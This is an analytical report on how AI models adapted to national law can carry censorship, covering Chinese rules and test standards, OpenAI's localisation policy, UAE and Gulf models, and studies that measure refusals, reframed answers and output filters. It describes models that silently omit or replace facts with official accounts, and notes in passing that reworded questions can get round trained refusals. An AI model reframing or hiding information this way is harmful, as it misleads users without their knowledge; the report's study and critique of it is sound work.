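# Jurisdiction-tuned AI models and the risk of built-in censorship

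## What is a jurisdiction-tuned model, and where can its answers be restricted?

A large language model produces text by applying patterns learned from a very large collection of documents. A few companies supply most of the leading models, and many governments want versions that fit their country, such as a chatbot that handles the local dialect, teaches the national curriculum or keeps to local law. This adaptation is called localisation. A jurisdiction-tuned variant is a version of a model with its behaviour changed to suit one country's law or norms. The question throughout this report is whether localisation also makes it easy for a state to suppress information.

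In August 2026 a researcher writing for the Japan Institute of International Affairs, a Tokyo think tank, asked nine models a yes-or-no question about human rights in Xinjiang, the home region of China's Uyghurs. The researcher asked each model ten times in Japanese, ten in English and ten in Chinese. *AIの回答は、中国と日本の主張のどちらを根拠にしているのか* (Furuta, 2026) lists the models, which include Claude, GPT and Gemini, sold across much of the world; Namazu, which Sakana AI makes for Japan; and Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Most of the nine answered in every language that serious abuses exist, according to *日智庫：中文問AI 三成答案偏中* (陳, 2026). The exception 陳 names is Kimi, which denied the abuses nine times out of ten in Chinese and declined to answer in all ten Japanese and all ten English attempts.

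Namazu is hard to place in that line-up because Sakana AI builds it from Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Sakana trained Kimi further on in-house data for Japanese and for Japanese business use, and tuned it to refuse less often on "certain topics", which the announcement does not list. So a variant for one country can start from a model that another country's rules have already shaped, and the variant's developer has to decide how to handle the effects of those rules.

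Some variants keep many of the original model's restrictions. In *日本向けにファインチューニングされた中国系大規模言語モデルに北京の検閲は残るか？*, 伊藤 and 高口 (2025) asked a Japanese variant of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, who Taiwan's president was. They asked in Chinese. The answer began by saying that Taiwan had been an inseparable part of China since ancient times. It then named Tsai Ing-wen as leader of the "Taiwan region" and advised against the word "president" because it might suggest an independent state. This is reframing, in which the model answers but omits key facts or replaces them with an official account. In a refusal, the model declines the request outright, as Kimi did in English.

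### What open weights are

A model's weights are the learned numbers, often billions of them, that turn a question into an answer. ChatGPT's weights stay on computers that OpenAI controls, and users send their questions there. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights instead, often on the public repository Hugging Face. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model privately and modify it. A derivative model, such as Namazu, is made by modifying another model's weights.

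Every copy of a model's weights includes the behaviour learned in training, but not anything the company adds around the weights, which stays on its own servers. The download also rarely comes with the training data, so a Japanese or Kenyan firm that builds on a foreign model gets that behaviour without a record of where it came from.

### The five places

| Place of restriction | Who controls it | Can the user see it? | Does it survive a download? |
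|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of pretraining data | The original developer | No | Yes, and it is the hardest to reverse |
| Post-training | The developer, then anyone who modifies the weights | Only its effects | Yes, until further training removes it |
| System prompt | The operator of the service | Usually not | No |
| Service-level filter | The operator of the service | Sometimes, when an answer vanishes | No |
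| Blocking by location | The provider, or a state through its networks | Yes | No, but it can prevent the download |

Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a collection of documents. Developers already filter that collection to remove duplicates, pornography and personal details. A simple filter drops every page that comes from a listed site or contains a listed word. A more expensive method is to train a second model to score each document. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, point out that the simple filter can remove a particular fact or historical event, but removing a viewpoint requires the scoring model. Either way, the developer must train from scratch, which only well-funded organisations can do. The resulting model cannot provide the removed information unless later training or the user's message supplies it.

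*Deep Ignorance* (2025) used such filtering to keep knowledge useful for biological weapons out of open-weight models with 6.9 billion weights. Its lightest filter removed 0.94% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining and 2.02% from the closing stage. The same technique can be applied to other subjects. China's standard for public AI services, for instance, bars state-blocked material from training data, and *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) notes that this rules out Wikipedia. A government can also shape training data without regulating developers. Pages that its censors delete from the public web never reach the companies that collect web pages for training, including foreign companies that have no wish to censor anything. To the user, the resulting gap looks like any other gap in the model's knowledge.

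Post-training comes next and turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In the most common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the first model's weights to favour answers that the second model scores highly. Whoever picks the raters, briefs them or assembles the pairs can push the assistant in a chosen direction. Some developers work from written principles instead, as Anthropic does in "Constitutional AI" and OpenAI in "Deliberative Alignment". Ball and Hackemann observe that this makes the assistant even easier to redirect, since editing a document takes less work than gathering new ratings. Changes made in post-training are stored in the weights, but they are shallower than gaps in pretraining, so later training can wear them away and cleverly worded questions can get round them.

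DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, shows how such a restriction appears to users. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked it to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. R1 left the reasoning section blank and declined. On other sensitive subjects, it left the section blank and then gave a stock passage praising China's position. The behaviour persisted when they ran the model privately, without DeepSeek's servers. Naseh and colleagues call R1 the first model with restrictions of this kind in its weights, which is doubtful because 伊藤 and 高口 had already reported evasive answers from open-weight Qwen models. Restrictions can also tighten from one release to the next. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) compared answers from the original R1 with those from its update, R1-0528. The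 original explored sensitive questions at length, sometimes using them to explain China's view, while the update tended to evade them with shorter, template answers.

The remaining three places lie outside the weights. A system prompt is a block of standing instructions that the operator of a service places before the user's first message, normally out of sight. Changing it takes little effort and has an immediate effect, but it is an imprecise way to control answers. Ball and Hackemann write that when Elon Musk disliked some answers from his company's chatbot Grok, the quick shift that followed apparently came from edits to its system prompt. One new instruction was to be more "politically incorrect", and the consequences included antisemitic answers and praise of Hitler. A person who runs downloaded weights writes the system prompt and can leave it empty.

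A service-level filter is a separate check that reads questions on the way in or answers on the way out. Users can sometimes see it remove an answer. When DW asked DeepSeek's chatbot in English whether Taiwan is a sovereign state, it produced a 662-word analysis of the island's government, recognition and legal status, and the service deleted the text seconds later. Ball and Hackemann recount that Financial Times reporters saw the Chinese model Yi-large give an answer critical of Xi Jinping, which was then replaced by a refusal. A filter that acts on the question leaves no deleted answer to notice, and its stock refusal may look exactly like one that comes from training. When the weights are public, a tester can tell the two apart by running the model privately and checking whether the refusal disappears, which would mean it came from the service.

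Blocking by location is the bluntest of the five because it removes the whole service rather than a single answer. Either the provider or a state can impose it. Sakana AI offers young companies free credit for Namazu but excludes those operating in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, citing European data-protection law. China began to block ChatGPT in February 2023. Such a block does not affect someone who already has a copy of an open-weight model, but a state can also restrict access to copies by blocking the sites that host them, as China did with Hugging Face in 2023.

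### Localisation, compliance and censorship

None of these five tools is specific to censorship. The same post-training process can teach a model Estonian grammar or teach it to avoid discussing a massacre, so the difference between censorship and other tuning must lie in what changes and on whose behalf.

The simplest case is localising language and tone. OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum and teaching methods. OpenAI promises in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that localisation in its own consumer products may affect language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. Taiwan's government-backed TAIDE, a variant of the American company Meta's Llama models, goes further. Its developers restricted the added training data to Taiwanese government documents, newspapers, research and other local publications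 because they wanted answers that fit Taiwan and not the mainland. This changes which facts are readily available to the model, but it is still localisation because the aim is to answer Taiwanese questions correctly.

A company can comply with a law without withholding information. Sakana AI excluded European companies because of data-protection law, which governs the handling of personal data, and nobody asked it to hide a fact. Other laws do apply to content. OpenAI says that when the law requires it to omit something, ChatGPT will include a notice in the same answer giving the type of information omitted and the reason. A user who reads the notice at least knows what to look for elsewhere.

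From here on, censorship means withholding or distorting information because a state requires it. Companies usually carry it out. The deleted criticism of Xi is an example, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI forbid content that harms the nation's image. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu define censorship almost the same way, as restrictions that a government mandates and that companies implement because regulations compel them to.

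Compliance and censorship overlap under this definition, because a censor's order is also a law. The definition would also cover a European rule that made a model withhold some unlawful statement. It therefore depends on the cause of a restriction, not on whether the restriction is justified. To judge that, Ball and Hackemann count a restriction as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or contest the decision. They accept that societies will keep disagreeing about borderline cases such as hate speech.

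One disputed case is the version of ChatGPT reportedly planned for the United Arab Emirates. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*, citing the news site Semafor, describes it as fitted to local dialect and law. In one participant's words, it is also meant to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise about facts.

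### Refusals that models share, and refusals peculiar to one developer

Nearly every commercial model refuses some requests, so a refusal alone is weak evidence that a model is jurisdiction-tuned. Naseh and colleagues distinguish "global censorship" from "local censorship." Global censorship covers requests that the leading models all refuse, such as those for weapons instructions, sexual material involving children, or help breaking into computer systems. Local censorship covers topics on which one developer's model refuses to answer or misleads while the others answer. Because their use of "censorship" doesn't require state involvement, "shared" and "developer-specific" refusals are safer names.

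Naseh and colleagues needed this distinction to choose their test questions. An existing collection of 1,156 questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party was unsuitable because many of them asked for something harmful and merely had a Chinese setting. OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of the collection. So they built their own set. They took topics from an archive of articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, gathered questions on them from Reddit, Twitter and a language model, and removed any question that at least one of three non-Chinese models flagged as unsafe. They put the rest to R1 and kept the roughly 10,030 that triggered its blank reasoning and stock replies.

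The method is sensible, but it depends on the comparison group. If all the reference models have inherited the same omission from a censored web, the comparison will not reveal it. A refusal can also come from either political censorship or ordinary tuning. Ito and Takaguchi report answers to a question from a Chinese test set about how to distort history on social media and damage the Communist Party's image. Qwen 14B declined, and so did Meta's Llama 2 13B, which explained that it was a "responsible human being". Meta had no duty to protect the Party, and Llama's general training against manipulation would account for its answer. Ito and Takaguchi concede that they cannot say exactly where political censorship ends and ordinary tuning begins.

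### When a state's role is in doubt

A developer-specific refusal still does not establish censorship, because the developer may have acted on its owner's opinions, as with Grok, or out of commercial caution. Pan and Xu add that Chinese and foreign models may differ because of training text that reflects another culture, different customer preferences, or fewer resources. A claim of censorship needs evidence that a state required the restriction, such as a law, an official order, or a pattern of answers that follows the law's categories and that the other explanations do not predict.

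A chatbot's answers can mislead people about why it gives them, as an accident in Taiwan shows. In October 2023 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, released a trial chatbot based on Llama 2. When asked who "our country's leader" was, it named Xi Jinping, and it gave 1 October, the mainland's national day, as Taiwan's own. Politicians treated the matter as a security threat, but nobody in Beijing had ordered these answers. Global Voices' *Taiwan struggles to combat Chinese influence in its generative AI tools* (2024) reports that a small team with little money had taken two mainland data sets, converted the simplified characters to traditional ones, and trained the model on the result.

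Information suppression is the term for cases like this, and for all those where the cause is unknown. It refers to the withholding or distortion itself, which a tester can establish by comparing an answer with the facts. Censorship is a narrower term because it also makes a claim about why this happened. The research literature does not consistently distinguish the two terms. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of DeepSeek, defines censorship as the suppression of content that someone considers objectionable, harmful or politically sensitive, without mentioning a state. The definition ranges from "hard" forms, such as an error message in place of an answer, to "soft" ones, such as evasive wording. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) uses the word as a neutral term for any restriction that a model's trainers impose, including safety training. Two papers can therefore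 report different amounts of "censorship" in the same model even if they agree about what every answer withholds or distorts.

Evidence of a state's role also varies in strength. China sets out its requirements in published regulations. In the United States, Ball and Hackemann describe growing pressure from the Trump administration on companies to remove instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion from their models. They place this alongside the Chinese case, but pressure is weaker than a licensing rule. A supporter would also say that deleting an instruction lifts a restriction. Testers can measure whether facts go missing from the answers afterwards, but it is much harder to find out whether the companies had a real choice.

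## Which companies and governments are adapting models to local law and norms?

In May 2025 OpenAI began offering governments a ChatGPT customised for their citizens through its OpenAI for Countries programme. OpenAI (2025) said the chatbot would suit each country's language and culture and help improve healthcare, education and public services. The company would also help partners build data centres in their own countries, and the partners would invest in Stargate, its data-centre construction project. OpenAI called the package "democratic AI", which includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies that bans political parties. According to *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the UAE would become the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide.

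OpenAI's own example of localisation is a pilot for Estonian students. It adapts ChatGPT Edu, the edition for schools and universities, which OpenAI says reached more than 30,000 Estonian students, educators and researchers in its first year. Saadjärv, of the national programme AI Leap, says in The Innovator's *Focus On AI* that Estonian experts in teaching methods helped develop the product and wanted pupils to use it to support their learning, not to cheat.

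A chatbot can follow a national curriculum without hiding facts. But telling it to do so is riskier in Jordan, Kazakhstan and the UAE, which are in OpenAI's first group of education partners. All three have laws against insulting their rulers, and a curriculum can contain an official account of history.

### What OpenAI promises, and to whom

OpenAI published its localisation policy on 6 February 2026. The policy builds on the Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave and that it uses to train them. Some commitments, which OpenAI calls red lines, apply to every deployment, including versions made for governments. OpenAI commits not to let its models enable violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also commits not to let anyone use them to manipulate or exclude people on a large scale, or to erode participation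 in civic life, and to protect users' privacy.

OpenAI's red lines do not include factual balance. Its promises not to alter facts and to mark legally required omissions apply only to its own consumer products, such as ordinary ChatGPT. It says it will also mark additions in those products, which matters because a state may prefer to insert its own account rather than delete someone else's. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI encourages outside developers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT accounts to follow the consumer principles, but does not require them to.

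| Commitment | OpenAI's consumer products | Outside developers and organisations' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| No persecution, mass surveillance or large-scale manipulation | Binding | Binding |
| Privacy | Binding | Binding |
| Easy access to safety-critical information | Binding | Encouraged |
| Localisation leaves the substance and balance of facts alone | Binding, apart from omissions the law requires | Encouraged |
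| A notice in the answer for each omission or addition | Binding | Encouraged |

OpenAI defends this split by saying that the consumer rules may not make sense everywhere and that people can always use the consumer product instead. That is reasonable for a shop's customer-service bot, but less convincing for a pupil whose school provides one chatbot, since the pupil would have to suspect it was leaving something out before looking elsewhere. Even the Estonian pilot seems to fall outside the stricter rules, because schools and universities hold ChatGPT Edu accounts as organisations.

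OpenAI's consumer promises also leave room for local law. The October 2025 Model Spec said localisation must never override OpenAI's firmer principles "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February policy lacks that phrase but still allows omissions that the law requires. If a country outlawed criticism of its king, ChatGPT could remove the criticism from an answer there and say that it had removed something and why, without breaking OpenAI's promises.

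Outside developers have more freedom, because the Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Developers and users cannot override rules at the top levels, root and system, but objectivity is a lower-level default that an explicit instruction can replace. OpenAI has a sensible reason for this, since a novelist or a debating coach may want a one-sided text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that requiring an explicit instruction keeps the change "transparent and legible". But the change is transparent mainly to whoever wrote the instruction. If a ministry puts it in a system prompt, the citizen asking the question will probably never see it. In the same essay, OpenAI pledges never to use its own system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose, but again only in first-party products.

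These terms appear to have survived the August 2026 revision of the Model Spec, the latest that OpenAI has described. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise the changes as covering teenagers, false premises in users' questions, and candour about what a model can do. The summary does not mention localisation or the red lines, though it does include "a few other small changes".

### The version planned for the UAE government

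*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), published in Semafor on the same day as OpenAI's policy, reported that the company was working with the AI conglomerate G42 on a variant for the UAE. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. OpenAI officials told Albergotti that the UAE's government would use this version. People familiar with the plan said it would accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. The details were unsettled, and Albergotti wrote only that the product "may" restrict content.

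The claim about the monarchy's political line has weaker support than later retellings suggest. It comes from one unnamed person who worked on the project, in Albergotti's paraphrase, and it describes what the UAE hopes for, not necessarily what OpenAI agreed to build. Still, that hope would fit Emirati law, because a 2021 cybercrime statute makes it an offence to publish material online that ridicules the state or damages its reputation.

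The government version is separate from the global ChatGPT, which OpenAI will continue to offer in the UAE. Albergotti reports that, in the global version, OpenAI plans to follow Emirati law where it prohibits certain content and to tell users when a restriction applies, which matches the February policy. The government version is harder to judge. If G42 or a ministry operates it, the promise about facts would not bind the operator, and only the red lines would still apply.

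A government tool can sometimes properly follow a political line. Civil servants everywhere draft speeches and letters that defend official policy, and an assistant that helps them do so deceives nobody. It would be a problem if a ministry offered the same model to citizens or schools as a general source of information. That might breach the red line on manipulation, but OpenAI would have to decide whether a slanted answer about the monarchy counts as manipulation, and it has financial ties to the UAE. Albergotti notes that MGX, an investment firm backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and that the UAE could be important to OpenAI's search for another $50 billion. These ties give OpenAI a motive to be accommodating, but they are not evidence that it has been.

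Nine months later, neither company appeared to have announced a ChatGPT variant that fitted Albergotti's description. The nearest thing is Seraj, an Arabic model for governments and businesses. Aletihad's *Inception42 launches Seraj to advance Arabic AI for government, enterprise applications* (2026) dates its launch to 2 July. Inception42, a G42 company, developed it with Microsoft by mid-training OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which means training it further at a stage that usually comes between pretraining and post-training. MENA Startup Digest's *Inception42 Partners With Microsoft to Launch Seraj, an Arabic-First AI for Enterprises* describes the added Arabic data as covering language, cultural knowledge, finance, law and "safety scenarios", but doesn't explain what counted as unsafe.

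Seraj may be the government version under another name, a step towards it, or a separate product. Seraj's method is a small reason to think it is separate, because Albergotti describes OpenAI adapting its models through post-training. Whatever its origin, Seraj is intended for education and media as well as government services, so it would be worth testing on political questions.

OpenAI's own work in Abu Dhabi has also expanded. On 2 November 2026 Crown Prince Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed watched the signing of four agreements with the company, according to the state news agency's account in Gulf News, *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), which does not mention a localised ChatGPT. Two of the deals apply OpenAI's models to the state oil company ADNOC and to Mubadala, a sovereign investor. A third translates government rules into a form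 that AI systems can read, so that they can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. This system is already used for food imports, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (2026). Fitting the model to local law makes its assessments easier to check, because each can be traced back to a rule, and an official makes the final decision.

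OpenAI and Inception42 also signed a five-year agreement to bring OpenAI's models to the UAE's government, businesses and schools. The use in schools deserves more scrutiny than the food permits because pupils will ask about history and politics. According to a senior Abu Dhabi official interviewed in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026), the partnership began early in 2026, around the time of Albergotti's report. The version Albergotti described may have grown into this wider programme, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

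### National models with other origins

The UAE also has Arabic models that do not depend on OpenAI. Inception, a G42 company, and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released the first version of Jais, with 13 billion weights, in 2023. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023) includes the system prompt for the model's public chat service. The developers told the model to avoid offensive, dangerous or illegal content, to protect users' "moral integrity", and not to create or share "misinformation or fake news". They also asked for answers that were "socially unbiased and positive in nature".

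The English prompt names no ruler, religion or forbidden subject, and most of it would suit an American chatbot. Its effect depends on how the model interprets the broad terms. "Illegal" could refer to the law of the UAE or of the user's country, and a government that punishes "false rumours" may define fake news in its own way. But Jais is an open-weight model, so anyone who runs it privately can remove the prompt. *Jais 2* (2026), the developers' more ambitious later work, covers dialects, poetry, cooking and the interpretation of dreams, and describes safety measures in data preparation and fine-tuning as well as in prompts. The measures in data preparation and fine-tuning are harder to remove because they affect the weights.

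Researchers who work on Arabic models also disagree with one another, or at least with ordinary usage, about how to separate culture from politics. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), a study of how appropriate models' answers are for Arabic speakers, uses a language model to pick out prompts about "Arabic cultural safety". It gives that model a definition that includes political conflicts, relations between faiths and references to institutions. The study uses the category only to select questions, and a good answer to a sensitive question may be a full one. But a developer who used the same category to decide what a chatbot should avoid would remove political discussion along with religious insults.

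In August 2025, HUMAIN, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched HUMAIN Chat, a chatbot built on an Arabic model called ALLaM. The company promoted the chatbot's grasp of Islamic culture and presented it as rooted in Saudi values. These claims could mean that the chatbot explains Ramadan well or that it will not discuss the crown prince, and only tests of its answers could show which.

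Singapore's national AI programme, AI Singapore, develops SEA-LION, a family of open-weight models for Southeast Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. It has built versions on models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. It warned that it had not aligned several releases for safety and told users to do this themselves. Each business or ministry that adopts one of these releases therefore writes its own content rules, on top of any behaviour that remains from the original model.

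### Why governments want their own versions

Language is the most straightforward reason for adapting a model. Developers built most large models primarily for English, and these models have handled Arabic dialects and cultural context poorly. The developers of Jais 2 blame a shortage of good training text, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inception, Cerebras, and MBZUAI Launch Arabic Open-weight LLM Jais 2*. A model that misunderstands a patient's dialect or a tenant's question about a contract serves the public poorly even if it has no political restrictions.

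Few countries can build a leading model from scratch. *Microsoft, Inception42 Launch Seraj, a GPT-4.1-Based Arabic AI Model* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) reports that companies in the region increasingly customise existing models because new ones need enormous computing power and data. Customising takes less of both, which explains why localisation is spreading well beyond authoritarian states.

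Local law is another, often good, reason for governments to adapt models. A permit checker has to apply Abu Dhabi's food rules, and a tax assistant that cited another country's code would be useless. Laws also govern how a service treats its users. OpenAI lists compliance with the European Union's data-protection law among the terms of Estonia's school deployment.

Governments also want to depend less on foreign suppliers. A ministry that relies on foreign AI will worry about losing access or sending citizens' records abroad. The Abu Dhabi permit system runs on processors inside the UAE, which helps keep records in the country but does little to secure access, because the models are still OpenAI's. Suppliers also retire models on their own schedule. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026, months before Inception42 launched Seraj on it, though developers could still use the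 model at that time. Open weights give a government more independence because it can keep a copy of the model and alter it.

A government that can correct a model's Arabic without asking an American company can also change the model's answers about the government. The UAE may want both better Arabic and a friendlier account of its monarchy, so evidence of the first motive does not rule out the second.

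### Pressure from democratic governments

Democratic governments also try to influence models' answers. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that directs US agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers to factual questions and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological "dogma", and includes systemic racism and unconscious bias among the concepts it rejects.

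The order sets a condition on federal purchases, so a company can decline federal contracts and sell the same model to everyone else. In China, by contrast, a provider must register a public chatbot before launching it. The order also allows suppliers to show compliance by disclosing documents such as system prompts and evaluations. It does not shield the president, so a model that criticises Trump accurately can satisfy both principles.

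But the order is not neutral about ideas. It singles out concepts that the administration's opponents tend to use, and officials who answer to the president apply it. Developers usually train one main model for many customers, so a change made to please the federal government could reach people who never use a federal service. The order's text does not require companies to drop well-supported findings about racial discrimination, but if a company did so in response, that would be information suppression to which the state contributed.

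European governments go further in one respect, because their speech laws apply to the public and not only to purchasers. Germany and France make Holocaust denial a crime. In November 2025, Paris prosecutors added French-language Grok posts that cast doubt on the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz to an existing investigation of Elon Musk's platform X. A chatbot can obey these laws and still give a complete history of the Holocaust, including what deniers claim and why they are wrong. To obey a ban on criticising a ruler, however, it would often have to omit true and important facts about that ruler.

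Some European laws come closer to protecting rulers. Spain punishes serious insults to the king, and Germany can impose heavier penalties for insulting politicians than for insulting other people. A cautious developer might make its chatbot blander about the Spanish king and German politicians. But these laws are subject to outside review. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights found that Spain had violated the free expression of Arnaldo Otegi, a Basque politician, by convicting him of insulting the king. An Emirati with the same complaint has no comparable international court.

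## What does China require of its models, and how do companies comply?

China's rules for chatbots apply before launch, whereas European speech laws mostly take effect after someone has published something unlawful. A Chinese technical standard sets the maximum percentage of bad answers a model may give and the maximum percentage of acceptable questions it may refuse.

### The 2023 Interim Measures

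Seven agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China and including the police ministry, issued the Interim Measures for generative AI in July 2023, and the rules took effect that August. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses such a service to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", according to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Communist Party has promoted these twelve slogans since 2012, and they include democracy, freedom, patriotism and harmony.

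The article also bans certain content. Some of the bans would be unremarkable in most countries, such as those on promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity. The political bans are broader, covering content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, undermines national unity or social stability, or harms the nation's image. An accurate account of a famine or a massacre could harm the nation's image, and the article makes no exception for true statements. Yet it also calls for accuracy, as Article 7 does for training data, so an accurate answer can satisfy one clause and violate another.

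Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The April 2023 draft would have required an assessment for every service offered to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The final wording exempts some narrow tools, but it almost certainly covers a general chatbot that discusses news and politics with millions of people.

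After filing, a provider still has duties under Article 14. If it discovers illegal content, it must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model to correct the fault and report the matter to the authorities. It must also act against anyone who uses the service to break the law, and report them. Article 21 mostly leaves penalties to existing laws on cybersecurity and data. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can warn a company, criticise it publicly or order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the company refuses to make them or the case is serious. Some cases can go to the police or the criminal courts.

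By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services nationally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 applications that use a model someone else has filed. The number of filed services is growing quickly. It was reportedly 611 in November 2025 and, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 748 by the end of that year. Each application must display its model's name and filing number, so users can check whether it has been filed or registered.

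### How the standard turns the law into pass marks

The Measures do not explain how a company could prove that its chatbot upholds socialist values. In February 2024 TC260, China's committee for cybersecurity standards, published a method in a technical document, TC260-003. A national standard based on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba's cloud business, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped to draft the national standard, alongside a research institute of the police ministry. The "T" means that the standard is recommended, not compulsory, but its introduction states that it supports filing and registration, so a company that ignored it would need another way to satisfy the regulator. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the standard's stricter parts may be hard to enforce in such a competitive industry.

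The standard sorts risky content into 31 types. The first eight largely repeat Article 4's forbidden list, and the next nine concern discrimination. The other fourteen include breaches of privacy and copyright, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

Companies must first check their training data. They sample each source before and after collecting from it, and must drop it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". A source can be a whole web domain, so a small share of a news site's articles could exclude the entire site. Ito and Takaguchi noted that the 2024 document also barred state-blocked material outright. The national standard's rules on data sources do not repeat that ban, though the 5% limit may exclude many of the same sites.

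For testing, a company compiles a keyword list and three banks of questions.

| What the company compiles | Minimum size | Smallest sample tested by hand | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, updated weekly | 10,000 | None set | None set |
| Questions to test for risky content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
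| Questions the model must answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The keyword list needs at least 200 terms for each of the eight political and public-order risks and 100 for each type of discrimination. These minimums account for only 2,500 of the 10,000 terms. The company chooses the rest, so a cautious one can go well beyond what the state has specified.

Suppose a company tests a chatbot. Of its 1,000 answers to the first bank of questions, 940 (94%) contain none of the risks, so it passes that test. It also passes the second, by refusing 291 (97%) of the 300 questions it must refuse. But it fails the third because it refuses 24 (8%) of the 300 questions it must answer, and the limit is 15 (5%). The company then retrains the model to refuse less often. It now refuses only 12 of the questions it must answer, but it also refuses only 282 of those it must refuse, three short of the 285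 (95%) required. To pass both refusal tests, the company has to train the model to distinguish the two kinds of questions, not just change how often it refuses overall.

The questions a model must answer have to cover China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs". Refusing to answer questions on these subjects counts against the model, while a frank answer may count as harming the national image. An answer that follows the official account avoids both problems. The standard does not require companies to reframe history, but it gives them good reason to do so rather than have their models refuse.

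Companies write their own questions, which weakens the test. Two services could both pass at 95% and behave quite differently if one company chose easier questions. The standard offers its test methods only "for reference", and readers cannot tell from its percentages what a particular regulator would accept.

### Why companies add filters to a model that already refuses

A note in the standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. The 90% pass mark therefore applies to the model itself, and a company cannot meet it just by adding a filter to an unrestricted model. This helps explain why so much of the restriction is built into the weights.

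A model that scores 90% can still give a forbidden answer to one risky question in ten, and Article 14 obliges the company to act on any illegal answer it discovers. Filters can catch many of the answers that training misses, and they are quicker to change. After a scandal or a protest, a company can add a name to its keyword list the same afternoon, while retraining and retesting a model takes longer. The standard also requires some checking outside the model. Companies must monitor what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden material. If a model runs on a phone, a keyword list on the phone must check its answers, so in that case the filter can be distributed with the model's weights.

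*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026) gives further reasons to use filters. Developers cannot remove every objectionable passage from vast training data, and a model can produce forbidden content in reply to an innocent question. Cleverly worded questions can also get around its trained refusals. The study looked for the filters directly.

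A chatbot's server sends each answer to the user's browser in small pieces, along with labels that the page does not display. The researchers had a program type each question into a fresh chat, at roughly human speed, and decrypted the traffic on their own machine. They could then compare the text that reached the browser with the text that stayed on the screen. When they asked Qwen who the leader of China was, the browser received an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed a warning about inappropriate content.

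The team worked with three experts on Chinese information controls to choose 80 questions likely to trigger censorship. In March 2025, they put each question to five services, five times each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They found search-stage blocks as well as input filters on questions and output filters on answers. Search-stage blocks occur while the service is looking up web pages or just afterwards, before it starts to write.

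| Service | Blocked at least once, English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | Commonest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 74% | 76% | 83% | Output (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% | 51% | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% | 38% | Output (62%) |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% | 28% | Input (74%) |
| Doubao, from ByteDance | 4% | 6% | 8% | Input (89%) |

These figures do not rank the services by openness. Ablove and colleagues counted only blocks from outside the model, so Doubao could block very little and still refuse or reframe many questions. The questions were also far more sensitive than an ordinary user's.

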